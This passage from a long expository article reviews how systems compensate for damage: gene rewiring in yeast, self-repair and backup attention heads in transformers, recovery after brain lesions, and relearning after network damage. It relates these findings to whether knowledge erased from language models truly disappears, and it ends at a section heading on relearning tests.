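A possible reason is that each compensating mutation changes how much other genes matter. Kingma, Glazenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network*, measured this for cell polarity, the process that determines where a yeast cell grows a bud. Deleting the gene BEM1 nearly abolishes polarity. Earlier work had shown that deleting two more genes, BEM3 and NRP1, almost completely restores it. One explanation is that, without BEM1, the rest of its pathway malfunctions and interferes with other pathways that could establish polarity, so disabling more of the faulty pathway would help.

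Kingma and colleagues compared this triple mutant with normal yeast. They inserted a mobile piece of DNA at random places in the genomes of both strains. An insertion usually disables the gene it lands in. They let the cells grow together and counted the insertions that remained in each gene. If many remain in a gene, cells tolerate its loss well.

Tolerance to loss differed for 883 genes, more than 13% of the genome. Roughly 470 had become harder to lose and 410 easier, and both groups included genes previously classified as essential. Many of the 883 had no obvious connection to polarity. Genes in the same process tended to shift in the same direction, and polarity genes were over-represented among those that had become harder to lose. The triple mutant therefore seems to depend more on the remaining polarity pathways, as the interference explanation predicts, but tolerance changed for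 many more genes than that explanation requires.

Some of the differences may come from the method. The two strains were known to have similar fitness only under standard conditions, but in this experiment the cells had to grow on the sugar galactose. Kingma and colleagues doubt that this explains much, partly because genes for using galactose were not over-represented among the affected metabolic genes. They did not test whether other ways of compensating for a deletion cause equally broad changes.

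### Limits of compensation

If a gene is essential, cells without it do not grow, so selection has no population to act on. But whether a gene is essential can depend on the rest of the genome, as the triple mutant and synthetic lethal pairs show. Compensation can also fail for nonessential genes. In the Szamecz experiment, 32% of the strains did not meet the criterion for compensation in any of their four populations.

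Compensation may work in one tissue and fail in another. Mice have three cyclin D genes, which help control cell division. If two are missing, the third becomes more active, and defects appear only in tissues where this does not happen. Mouse cells without a different gene, Azi1, still form cilia, the hair-like structures on their surface. However, the mutant mice do not compensate for the loss when they form sperm tails.

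Transcriptional adaptation may also change gene activity without restoring the lost function, since it is triggered by matching sequences and not by the loss itself. In *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation* (2022), Fernandez-Abascal, Wang and colleagues studied three mutations in the worm gene clh-1, which encodes a chloride channel. One doubled the activity of a related gene, clh-4. Another roughly halved clh-4 activity and reduced clh-2 activity by about two-thirds. The third produced no premature stop signal and did not change the activity of either gene. Worms with either of the first two mutations had many more offspring than those with the third, which suggests some compensation. But all three mutants were equally insensitive to touch on the nose.

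A strain that has recovered in one environment may still do badly in another. Szamecz and colleagues grew 237 evolved populations in 14 other environments, with different nutrients and stresses. Compared with before evolution, fitness was higher in 52% of the combinations of population and environment and lower in 8%. Populations that had started from the same deletion also differed more from each other in these environments than in the one where they had evolved. Animals that look healthy can also have hidden weaknesses. *Zebrafish null mutants of Sept6 and Sept15 are viable but more susceptible* describes larvae that reach normal length without either of two genes for septins, a family of structural proteins. The mutant mRNA decays, but the other septin genes do not become significantly more active, and the larvae are more vulnerable than normal fish to infection with Shigella bacteria.

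## Compensation inside a network whose weights are fixed

A language model can compensate for a missing component within a single forward pass, with no change to its weights. If an experimenter ablates an attention head that supports the right answer, the model's score for that answer often falls less than the head's contribution would suggest, because later components change what they add. This effect, called self-repair, matters for erasure because ablation is one of the main ways to find which parts of a network hold a concept.

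### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A transformer's last step converts the final representation into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes that token. Since the final representation is the sum of everything the components wrote to the residual stream, each component has its own share in the logit. If o is a component's output and w is the direction that scores the correct next token, then

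direct effect = w · o

The total effect of an ablation also includes everything that later components do differently as a result:

total effect = logit after ablation − logit before ablation

If no later component depended on the ablated one, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the discrepancy:

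self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5. Ablating the head reduces this effect to about zero, a change of −0.5, but the logit changes by only −0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, the formula would give −0.3, which means that later components worked less well without the head. They call this downstream breakage.

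### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, discovered the phenomenon in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Three heads in the later layers, the "name movers", attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. When the team knocked out all three, other heads that normally did little of this copying took it over. The team called these "backup name movers".

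They also found two "negative name movers", which attend to the correct name and lower its logit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when these heads no longer receive the name movers' signal, they attend to both names about equally, so they stop singling out the correct name for suppression. Knocking out the name movers therefore removes some of the suppression of "Mary" along with the support for it.

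One suspected cause of self-repair was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They ablated whole layers while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 increased the direct effect of those in layer 20. The researchers named this after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the leading answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

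McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how these two responses differ. A component x copies the input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is a later component. If f always equals −x, the output is zero whether or not x is ablated. If f is zero while x works and equals u once x is ablated, the output is always u. Ablating x has no total effect in either circuit, but f cancels x in the first and replaces it in the second. Later studies disagree about which circuit better describes real networks.

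### Partial, noisy repair

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary training text, using up to a million tokens per model. On the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost effect, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that a single clear explanation was unlikely, and described two mechanisms that each account for part of the self-repair.

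One is LayerNorm, the rescaling step that divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and the division amplifies everything that remains. For a head with no components after it, the logit changes by

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other part of the network has taken over the head's function.

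The other mechanism is anti-erasure, a partial version of the standing opponent in the toy model. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later one adds −0.7x in response, for a net effect of 0.3x. Ablating the first component also removes the second's contribution, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the other 0.7x counts as self-repair under the formula. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a few MLP neurons at a time. In over 40% of cases in Llama-7B, the most effective of the layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt.

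Rushing and Nanda also speculate about why spare heads exist. The residual stream may hold a draft of the answer, with each layer correcting the errors that remain. Several heads could then be able to move a name, and each would do so only if no earlier head had. In support, they report that the backup heads move names on other kinds of text, and start doing so on this task if they receive the same input as the name movers. However, the network doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that copy information from the previous token, which is evidence against the idea.

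### Detecting a dormant backup

Ablating components one at a time can miss a backup. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. As with the copied bit and synthetic lethal genes, removing both groups together did more damage than the two separate removals added up, in this case 1.9 times as much.

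To confirm that the backups' response caused the repair, the team removed the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had risen, so other components presumably compensated in turn.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component as long as the primary component works. Reduced to a single logit, their construction is

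logit = base + q + (1 − q) · b

Here q is 1 while the primary works and 0 after its removal, and b is 1 while the backup works and 0 after its ablation. A third component, n, is just as active as the backup but does not appear in the formula.

While q = 1, the backup's term is multiplied by zero, so ablating b has no effect on the logit. Ablating n has no effect either. The same is true of small adjustments to b or n, so gradient-based methods cannot distinguish them. Once the primary is removed, the logit is base + b. The backup now makes up for the entire loss, and ablating it lowers the logit by 1, while ablating n still has no effect.

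The proof covers any score computed only from a component's activity in the intact model, its gradient there and the effect of ablating it alone. It doesn't cover methods that trace the connections between components, because the term (1 − q) · b is present in the intact model and tracing could reveal it.

Conditional co-ablation measures the effect of ablating each candidate twice, once with the primary components present and once without them, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. Gong and colleagues evaluated the method by calculating the probability that a known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 by chance.

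| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best method that uses only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect after the primaries are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth of the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The result depends on which heads are removed. The team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. With the 16 closest matches as the "primary" set, the score averaged 0.40.

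The score of 0.941 slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because researchers had identified the eight backups by removing the same three heads. Only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, and the method scored 0.557 out of 1 on a stricter measure that rewards ranking them at the top. The evidence is weaker beyond this one circuit. The ranking agreed with direct measurements of repair in eleven of twelve tests across four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. An analyst also has to know the primary components before starting the search.

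### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They propose that the components that seem to compensate are already coupled to the ablated signal in the intact model, usually in opposition to it, so ablation releases an effect that was already present rather than recruiting new components.

In one study, four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

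Their central idea is to treat an ablation as a quantity. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, m the midpoint between that and its activation on the partner statement, and v the value the experimenter imposes. Their formula for the dose is equivalent to

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the partner statement.

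Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the activation to zero, the simplest kind of ablation, gives the true statement a dose of (0 − 4) / (6 − 4) = −2. This replaces the signal for "true" with an exaggerated signal for "false" instead of deleting it. On the false statement, the same ablation gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the existing signal. Replacing the activation with its average over a balanced set of statements gives a dose close to 0 overall, but the dose can still be far from 0 on individual pairs. Experimenters who use these standard ablations therefore give different prompts different doses without choosing them.

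Ahmad and colleagues then held the core at several doses and measured what other parts of the model contributed to the verdict. They worked with neurons and with similar single directions inside attention heads and MLP layers. A direction's contribution, E, is the loss of margin when they replace its activation with the one it has on the partner statement. They propose that this follows a straight line:

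E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is the strength of its coupling to the core. A counterweight is a direction with negative γ, and a relay is one with positive γ. For one neuron in Gemma, the fitted value of "own" is −0.195 and that of γ is −0.653. The neuron therefore contributes about −0.85 in the intact model, −0.20 at dose 0 and +0.46 at dose −1. Someone who compared only the first two contributions would record 0.65 of self-repair, although the neuron works against the correct verdict in both cases.

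Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. A direction counted as following the law if its slope differed reliably from zero, which tests for coupling but not for linearity. The proportion of counterweights partly reflects the researchers' choice of directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

If a spare part switches on after a loss, the response should stay flat up to some dose and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then took new measurements at +½ and −½. The typical prediction was off by 9% of the direction's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch but weaker evidence for a straight line, because the new doses lie between the old ones and a simple curve through the same three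 points reduced the misfit about sixfold. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the law no longer holds.

Some of the coupling is visible in the weights. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have stronger coupling, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The alignment does not predict whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay.

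### Release or recruitment

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their method on the name task in GPT-2 small. The method could be applied to ten heads, and seven of them followed the law, all as counterweights. From this, the researchers conclude that the backup heads were only releasing a coupling that was already active.

A component can have a negative slope without having opposed the answer before ablation. The dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof is an example. Its contribution is 1 − q, which is a straight line with own = 1 and γ = −1 if q can take values between 0 and 1. That makes it a counterweight by the definition above, although it contributes nothing in the intact model and everything once the primary is removed. Some of the measured counterweights also supported the verdict before ablation, including one in Mistral that contributes about +0.22 in the intact model and +0.30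 at dose 0. The data therefore support a fixed coupling that exists before any ablation. Whether to call its consequences "release" or "recruitment" depends on what the component contributed in the intact model, which varies from case to case.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both processes on the name task. In GPT-2 XL, they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the name and divided the resulting 0.97 logits of repair exactly among its sources: 0.32 from weaker suppression, 0.51 from all other heads and MLP layers together, and 0.14 from rescaling.

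In the Pythia models, they then hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads while leaving it visible to the rest of the network. The suppression heads suppressed the answer less, as expected if they directly oppose the signal they receive. The backup heads barely responded, or contributed slightly less than before. They must therefore respond to wider changes in the computation, not just to the loss of that input. This is compatible with the dose account, because γ includes indirect routes, but a direct connection from the ablated part to its backup can't fully explain the compensation.

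Repair also shrank as models grew. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, repaired about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the largest, with 12 billion, repaired about 0.12. The largest model still had working backups, since preventing the strongest ones from responding made the damage clearly worse, but together they helped little. These results all come from sentences built on a few dozen templates, so they may not hold for other abilities.

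The studies differ most on how much repair comes from LayerNorm or its simpler variants:

| Study | Intervention | Share due to rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Ablating single heads in many models | About 30% of the head's direct effect |
| Gong and colleagues | Ablating three name movers in GPT-2 small | About 20% of the growth in the backups' effect |
| Gupta and colleagues | Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL | About 14% of the repair |
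| Ahmad and colleagues | Shifting the core towards its opposite value | At most 4.5% of the change in a neuron's contribution |

The percentages are shares of different quantities, and Rushing and Nanda regard theirs as a rough indication. Much of the gap also comes from the difference between the interventions. Deleting an output tends to shrink the residual stream, which triggers the amplification, whereas shifting a neuron towards its opposite value replaces the old signal with a new one. Ahmad and colleagues state that their low figure doesn't carry over to deletion. They have a strong argument that rescaling can't explain their own results. Rescaling multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one, but several of their neurons switched from opposing to supporting.

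The evidence for their account comes from one task, in which the verdict is read at a single token. The account has not been tested on longer generated answers, where a model could compensate over many tokens.

### What an ablation leaves in place

In the name task, self-repair doesn't regenerate deleted information. The ablation disables three of the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, but the name is still in the prompt, and the backup heads read it from the same source. If an edit removed all information about a concept from everything the later layers receive, no later component could restore it. Self-repair therefore doesn't show that complete erasure is impossible.

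McGrath and colleagues used factual prompts, which are closer to the kind of knowledge that engineers want to remove because the answers come from the weights. But they too measured recovery by the answer's score, which weaker suppression and rescaling can raise without supplying any of the information the ablated part carried. They leave open whether the compensating layers also replace the internal features the lost layer would have provided. Elazar and colleagues' experiments on BERT bear more directly on that question, because later layers made deleted part-of-speech information readable again.

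Information can also remain after all of a layer's heads are ablated, because the residual stream already carries it. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers to continue arithmetic sequences and found that the models often continued them correctly even when some of the input numbers were corrupted. Ablating all eight heads in any one layer left accuracy close to its previous level on average, which Garg and Beck attribute to the signal accumulated in the stream. They treat recovery from a damaged input as separate from self-repair, but an engineer who ablates one layer to remove a concept faces the same obstacle.

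Because of self-repair, a component may be important even if ablating it does no harm. An engineer who tests components one at a time may underrate the main carrier of a concept, because others make up for its loss, and overlook the backups, because they do little until it is gone. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that in transformers trained to sort, ablating single components of one class changed accuracy by 3.1% on average, while ablating the whole class lowered it by 25.4%, although this varied widely between training runs. Joint ablations are thus a better guide to where a concept resides, but the number of possible combinations grows too fast to test them all.

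Measurements on fixed weights may also become invalid once training resumes. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which the self-repair of one name mover in GPT-2 small grew steadily as the researchers fine-tuned the model on the name task.

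## Recovery after brain lesions, and relearning after damage

A language model with fixed weights can compensate for an ablation only within a single forward pass, but an injured brain can keep changing for months. A skill lost on the day of the injury may therefore return later. Researchers have long disputed whether such recovery means that the brain stores its memories in many places.

### Lashley's mazes

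In the 1920s, the psychologist Karl Lashley tried to find out where a rat keeps its memory of a maze. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes how he trained many rats on many kinds of maze, counted their wrong turns, and removed systematically varied pieces of cortex. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology* describes an experiment in which 19 rats learned a maze, then ran it again after injuries to 14 to 50% of their cortex. How badly they did depended on how much cortex they had lost, but hardly at all on which part.

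Lashley drew two conclusions in his 1929 book *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*. The first, mass action, is that performance of a complex task declines in proportion to the amount of cortex destroyed. The second, equipotentiality, is that any intact part of the relevant tissue can do the work of the missing part. He did not apply these principles to every brain function. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley noted that some abilities depend on one area in an all-or-nothing way, while others decline with the extent of the injury.

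Critics objected that a rat can find its way through a maze by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements. Suppose four patches of cortex each handle one kind of cue, and losing any one of them adds ten errors. Losing three would then add thirty. These rats would show both mass action and equipotentiality, although each patch does one specific thing and none has a backup. Lashley had part of an answer. In 1943, he reported that rats blinded before they learned a maze still lost the habit when he removed their visual cortex, so that area must contribute something besides sight. But he also acknowledged, in notes quoted in *The Influence of “Background Theories”*, that the maze habit was "an extremely complex thing" that nobody had come close to analysing.

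The same objection applies to neural networks. If accuracy on a broad test falls steadily as an experimenter ablates more components, the network may hold many copies of one concept, or the test may measure many separate abilities.

### Several systems for one task

People can do many tasks in more than one way. A reader can pronounce "mint" by sounding out its letters or by recognising the whole word. If each method depends on a different brain system and either system is enough on its own, the reader fails only when both are damaged. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, point out that the usual research methods miss this arrangement. A patient who has lost one system may perform normally, and a brain scan of a healthy person may show both systems active without revealing that either alone would be enough.

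They therefore propose alternating between the two methods. A researcher scans patients who can still do the task after losing one system, sees which other areas are active, and then looks for patients who have lost those areas as well. Conditional co-ablation, the search for backup heads in GPT-2, follows the same logic, except that an experimenter can ablate any pair of heads instead of waiting for a patient with the right two injuries.

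People can also differ in which brain system supports an ability. *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) distinguishes this case, where each person has only one sufficient system, from the case where one brain has several. If half of a group relies on system A and the other half on system B, destroying A eliminates the ability in half the patients and leaves it intact in the rest. An average over the group would wrongly suggest that everyone depends partly on A.

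According to Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, damage to one hemisphere often has little or no effect, while damage to both can be catastrophic even if the total amount of lost tissue is the same. They found the same difference in an artificial network with distributed representations, including a simple feedforward version, so the difference does not require a special biological repair process.

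### Three ways to regain a score

When a patient or an animal improves after an injury, the original circuit may have survived and recovered from a temporary disturbance, or other tissue may have taken over its function. *Multiple neural systems sustaining cognitive functions* distinguishes immediate takeover by an existing but dormant system from slow reorganisation that builds a new one. A third possibility is that the patient or animal has learned a new strategy. A rat that used to run a maze by sight might, without regaining the ability it lost, learn to follow the walls with its whiskers and make as few errors as before.

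A score alone cannot distinguish these cases. Filming the animal's movements may reveal a new strategy, and a second lesion may reveal which tissue has taken over. Withholding practice also helps, because an animal is unlikely to learn a new strategy for a task it never performs. Reorganisation seems to depend on learning too. *Recovery after brain injury* describes monkeys that retrieved food pellets from either a large or a small well. The cortical region representing the fingers expanded only in monkeys that used the small well, which required a new skill, so repeated finger movement alone was not enough.

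Similarly, an edited language model that regains its score on Harry Potter questions may have either recovered the facts or learned to exploit the format of the questions.

### Why silencing can do more harm than removal

Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, trained rats to press a lever twice, typically 700 milliseconds apart, to earn water. The task required a precisely timed sequence of movements but not fine control of the paw, and each rat developed its own stereotyped routine to fill the interval. Rats that had mastered the task could still perform it after losing their motor cortex. To test learning, the team compared 11 rats that had lost their motor cortex before training with 15 intact ones. Ölveczky (2015), who led the group, concluded in a lecture on the experiment that motor cortex is needed to learn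 these skills but not to execute them.

The memory, or at least a sufficient copy of it, must therefore have been outside the motor cortex. But in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) briefly silenced the motor cortex of five trained rats with the drug muscimol, and this severely disrupted the skill, even though the drug directly affected far less tissue than the earlier lesions had removed. The team later destroyed the motor cortex of the rat that had received the weakest dose, and ten days afterwards it performed as well as before.

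As with gene knockdowns and knockouts, the less drastic intervention did more visible harm. Otchy and colleagues investigated the reason in zebra finches, whose song circuit is better understood. An area called Nif sends signals to HVC, which the birds need to time their song. Finches with a destroyed Nif sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Finches whose Nif was silenced with a drug sang within about 20 minutes of the injection, but produced the unstructured babble of a young bird or of an adult without HVC. Injecting the same dose just above Nif had no such effect, so the drug was probably not leaking into HVC.

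The team destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC to see what happened during those two days. In the four birds with large enough lesions, HVC activity dropped at once and the first songs were often degraded. Spontaneous activity recovered within hours. The songs were reliably back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity that accompanied them was back to normal by the third.

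The researchers reproduced this with a simulated chain of neurons. Without input from Nif, many neurons did not reach their firing threshold, so activity slowed or died out before the end of the chain. When each neuron gradually lowered its threshold until it was as active as before, the chain worked again. The simulation correctly predicted that songs would slow down and break off early after the lesion. Other mechanisms could produce the same result, and the corresponding circuit in rats is unknown.

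The animals regained their own individual movements and songs without practising the affected skill in the meantime, which is strong evidence that the original memory had survived. Otchy and colleagues call an area such as Nif permissive for a skill if the skill depends on the area's activity but not on any information from it. An instructive area provides information that the rest of the system lacks.

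An ablation in a language model resembles the drug more than the lesion, because the later layers receive unfamiliar inputs and their weights cannot adapt. Performance may therefore collapse even if the ablated component held none of the knowledge being tested. With further training, the later layers can adjust, much as HVC did.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from recovery that the damaged area was never involved. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues note in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* that recovery after a lesion can cast doubt on whether the area was ever directly involved, but that an area that was involved may also have been replaced. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that animals needed their cortex to start and carry out a learned reach for a food pellet, including the steps that required no dexterity. That experiment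 inactivated the cortex only briefly, so some of the effect may have been indirect. The task also differed, since the animals had to reach an exact location, while Kawai's rats only had to time an interval. Results from one of Kawai's rats support the idea that this difference in task mattered. Unlike the others, it made precise movements to the lever, and its performance fell significantly after the damage to its cortex.

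### Losses that last

The surviving lever-press skill is an unusually favourable case. Ölveczky told the Harvard Gazette (*Creatures of habit*, 2015) that many mammals, including humans, need motor cortex for fine, dexterous movements, and that lesions often severely impair them.

Even the lever-press skill disappears if the experimenter interrupts the right pathway. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, studied two pathways into the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps control movement. Silencing the neurons that run there from motor cortex had no effect on rats that already knew the task, although rats could not learn the skill without them. When the researchers silenced the neurons from the thalamus instead, trained rats lost the routine, went back to pressing the lever in the way typical of their species, and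 could not relearn the task. This loss resists retraining, but the intervention also removed the rats' ability to learn the skill, and an engineer would usually want to preserve the ability to learn.

The best-known case of permanent loss in humans is that of Henry Molaison. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both his medial temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and he could not form lasting new memories of events from then until his death in 2008.

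*Rehabilitation of brain damage* (1999) proposes that recovery depends on how many connections a circuit has lost. A circuit that has lost few tends to recover unaided, but a major loss destroys its function permanently, and the patient has to find another way to perform the task. Recovery therefore does not always follow brain damage, just as genetic compensation does not always occur.

### Savings

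A memory can also leave a trace that no test of recall detects. In 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then learned the same lists again. He measured what remained by the time he saved:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

If a list took 1,000 seconds to learn and 660 seconds to relearn a day later, the savings were 34%, about what Ebbinghaus found after one day. After a month they were still about 21%. Someone who can't recall a single syllable of a list may still relearn it faster than they would learn a new one.

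Savings are evidence of a surviving memory only if people relearn an old list faster than they learn an equally difficult new one at the same stage of practice. People get better at memorising with practice, so a second session may be quicker even with unfamiliar material.

Researchers have triggered a seemingly lost memory in mice without any relearning. In 2015, Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues labelled the neurons in the hippocampus that were active while mice learned to fear a chamber. They then gave the mice a drug that blocks protein production, which lasting memories normally require. The next day, the mice showed little fear in the chamber. But when the researchers activated the labelled neurons with light, the mice froze as if they remembered it. The drug had suppressed recall without deleting everything that supported the memory.

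### Why relearning some items restores others

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski found a related effect in artificial networks in 1986. They trained a network to link written words to their meanings, added random noise to its weights and trained it again. It relearned faster than it had originally learned. It also improved on words left out of the retraining, although the spelling of one word doesn't indicate the meaning of another.

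In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a network with 100 hidden units to link 100 random ten-bit patterns to 100 others. They then taught it five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. Next, they retrained it on some of the old pairs and tested it on the rest. Early in retraining, the pairs left out improved nearly as much as those included, even when only ten of the hundred were included.

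Hinton and Plaut attribute the recovery of pairs that were not retrained to distributed storage. The pairs share weights, so retraining on some of them pushes those weights back towards their old values, which helps the others too.

A network with two weights and one output shows how retraining on one input can partly restore the response to another. Suppose it has learned to turn the input a = (1, 0) into 1 and b = (1, 1) into 2, which requires weights of (1, 1). Damage changes the weights to (1.4, 1.2), so the outputs are 1.4 and 2.6. Retraining on a alone, just enough to halve its error, changes the weights to (1.2, 1.2). The output for b is now 2.4, closer to the correct value of 2, although the network was not retrained on b.

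Not all damage has this result. If the damage had changed the weights to (1.4, 0.4), the output for b would have been 1.8, and the same retraining on a would have lowered it to 1.6, further from the correct value. The improvement is an average over all the directions in which random damage could move the weights.

Let g be the random change to the weights. The error on a is then g·a, and the error on b is g·b. A small step of retraining on a, with step size ε, changes the error on b to

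g·b − ε(g·a)(a·b)

If a and b overlap positively, their errors tend to have the same sign, so correcting the error on a also reduces the error on b. If the overlap is negative, the errors tend to have opposite signs, but the effect of the correction on b also changes sign, so the error on b still shrinks on average. The expected benefit is proportional to (a·b)², so it is never negative and is zero only if the inputs are orthogonal.

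For long random inputs made of zeros and ones, retraining on one pair helps another about a quarter as much as retraining on that other pair directly. These benefits add up, so if the network retrains on 50 of 100 pairs, each of the other 50 receives 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units of improvement. Each retrained pair receives one unit from its own retraining and 49 × 0.25 from the others, or 13.25 in total. At the start of retraining, the other 50 therefore improve 94% as much as the retrained pairs. Hinton and Plaut confirmed this figure in simulations of networks without hidden units.

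The benefit does not depend on how far the damage moved the weights, but it fades as retraining continues. Once the network has corrected its errors on the practised pairs, the remaining damage lies in directions in weight space that do not affect its output on those pairs. If inputs average zero, the transfer between two random pairs shrinks as networks grow, but a larger network can also hold more pairs, so retraining on a fixed fraction of them has the same relative effect.

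In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp prove that this kind of recovery necessarily follows from distributed storage of associations in their network models. They also report it in people: relearning some words of a forgotten language appears to bring back others.

This effect can be better evidence of a surviving memory than relearning speed alone. A network that had never learned the random pairs would improve very little on the pairs left out of retraining, because random pairs have no common pattern to learn. Real facts do share patterns, so even a model that had never learned them might infer some of the left-out facts from the ones it was trained on.

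The theorem assumes random damage, but an engineer who erases a concept chooses how to change the weights. Some changes make retraining on one item harm another, as in the example with weights of (1.4, 0.4). An engineer could in principle choose such a change, so the theorem alone does not show that every deliberately erased concept will return.

### Where the damage is, and which items to retrain

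Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, asked why some patients with reading disorders regain words they have not practised while others do not. One patient, EE, had trouble connecting written words with their meanings after a fall. He practised half of the 54 common words he had misread, using cards with pictures as memory aids. His accuracy rose from 44% to 100% on those words and from 44% to 85% on the other half. His performance had been stable beforehand, so spontaneous recovery does not explain the improvement.

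Plaut damaged a network that converted the spelling of 40 words into their meanings. One set of connections near the input processed the spelling, and another set near the output turned an approximate meaning into an exact one. He removed enough connections from one set or the other to reduce accuracy to about 20%, then retrained the network on half the words.

| Connections removed | Practised words | Unpractised words |
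|---|---|---|
| Half of those that clean up meanings | Above 90% in under 20 sweeps | Rose from 20% to 68% |
| 30% of those that process spelling | Above 90% after more than 40 sweeps | No improvement |

Words with similar meanings need similar corrections, so what the clean-up connections relearn for "cat" also helps with "dog". The connections near the input have to relearn each word separately, because words with similar spellings do not generally have similar meanings. These results also extend the earlier explanation, because the missing connections never came back and the surviving ones had to compensate for them rather than just return to their old values.

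In a second simulation, Plaut trained a network on 100 artificial words, some with meanings typical of their category and some with unusual ones. Retraining on unusual words improved performance on unpractised words more than retraining on typical words did, mainly because retraining on typical words made the network worse at the unusual ones. Plaut compares the words to scattered points, where the average of the outlying points lies near the centre but the average of the central points is far from the outliers. If the pattern holds for larger networks, retraining an edited model only on the most typical facts about a subject could underestimate how much knowledge the model has kept. Plaut examined the speed and extent of relearning further in a longer article with the same main title (1996).

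## Retraining after removal from the weights

Researchers most often test an edited language model by training it further and checking whether the removed knowledge comes back. It usually does, and they often conclude that the edit only hid the knowledge. But if the retraining data contain the removed facts, the model may have learned them again.

### What a relearning test has to control for

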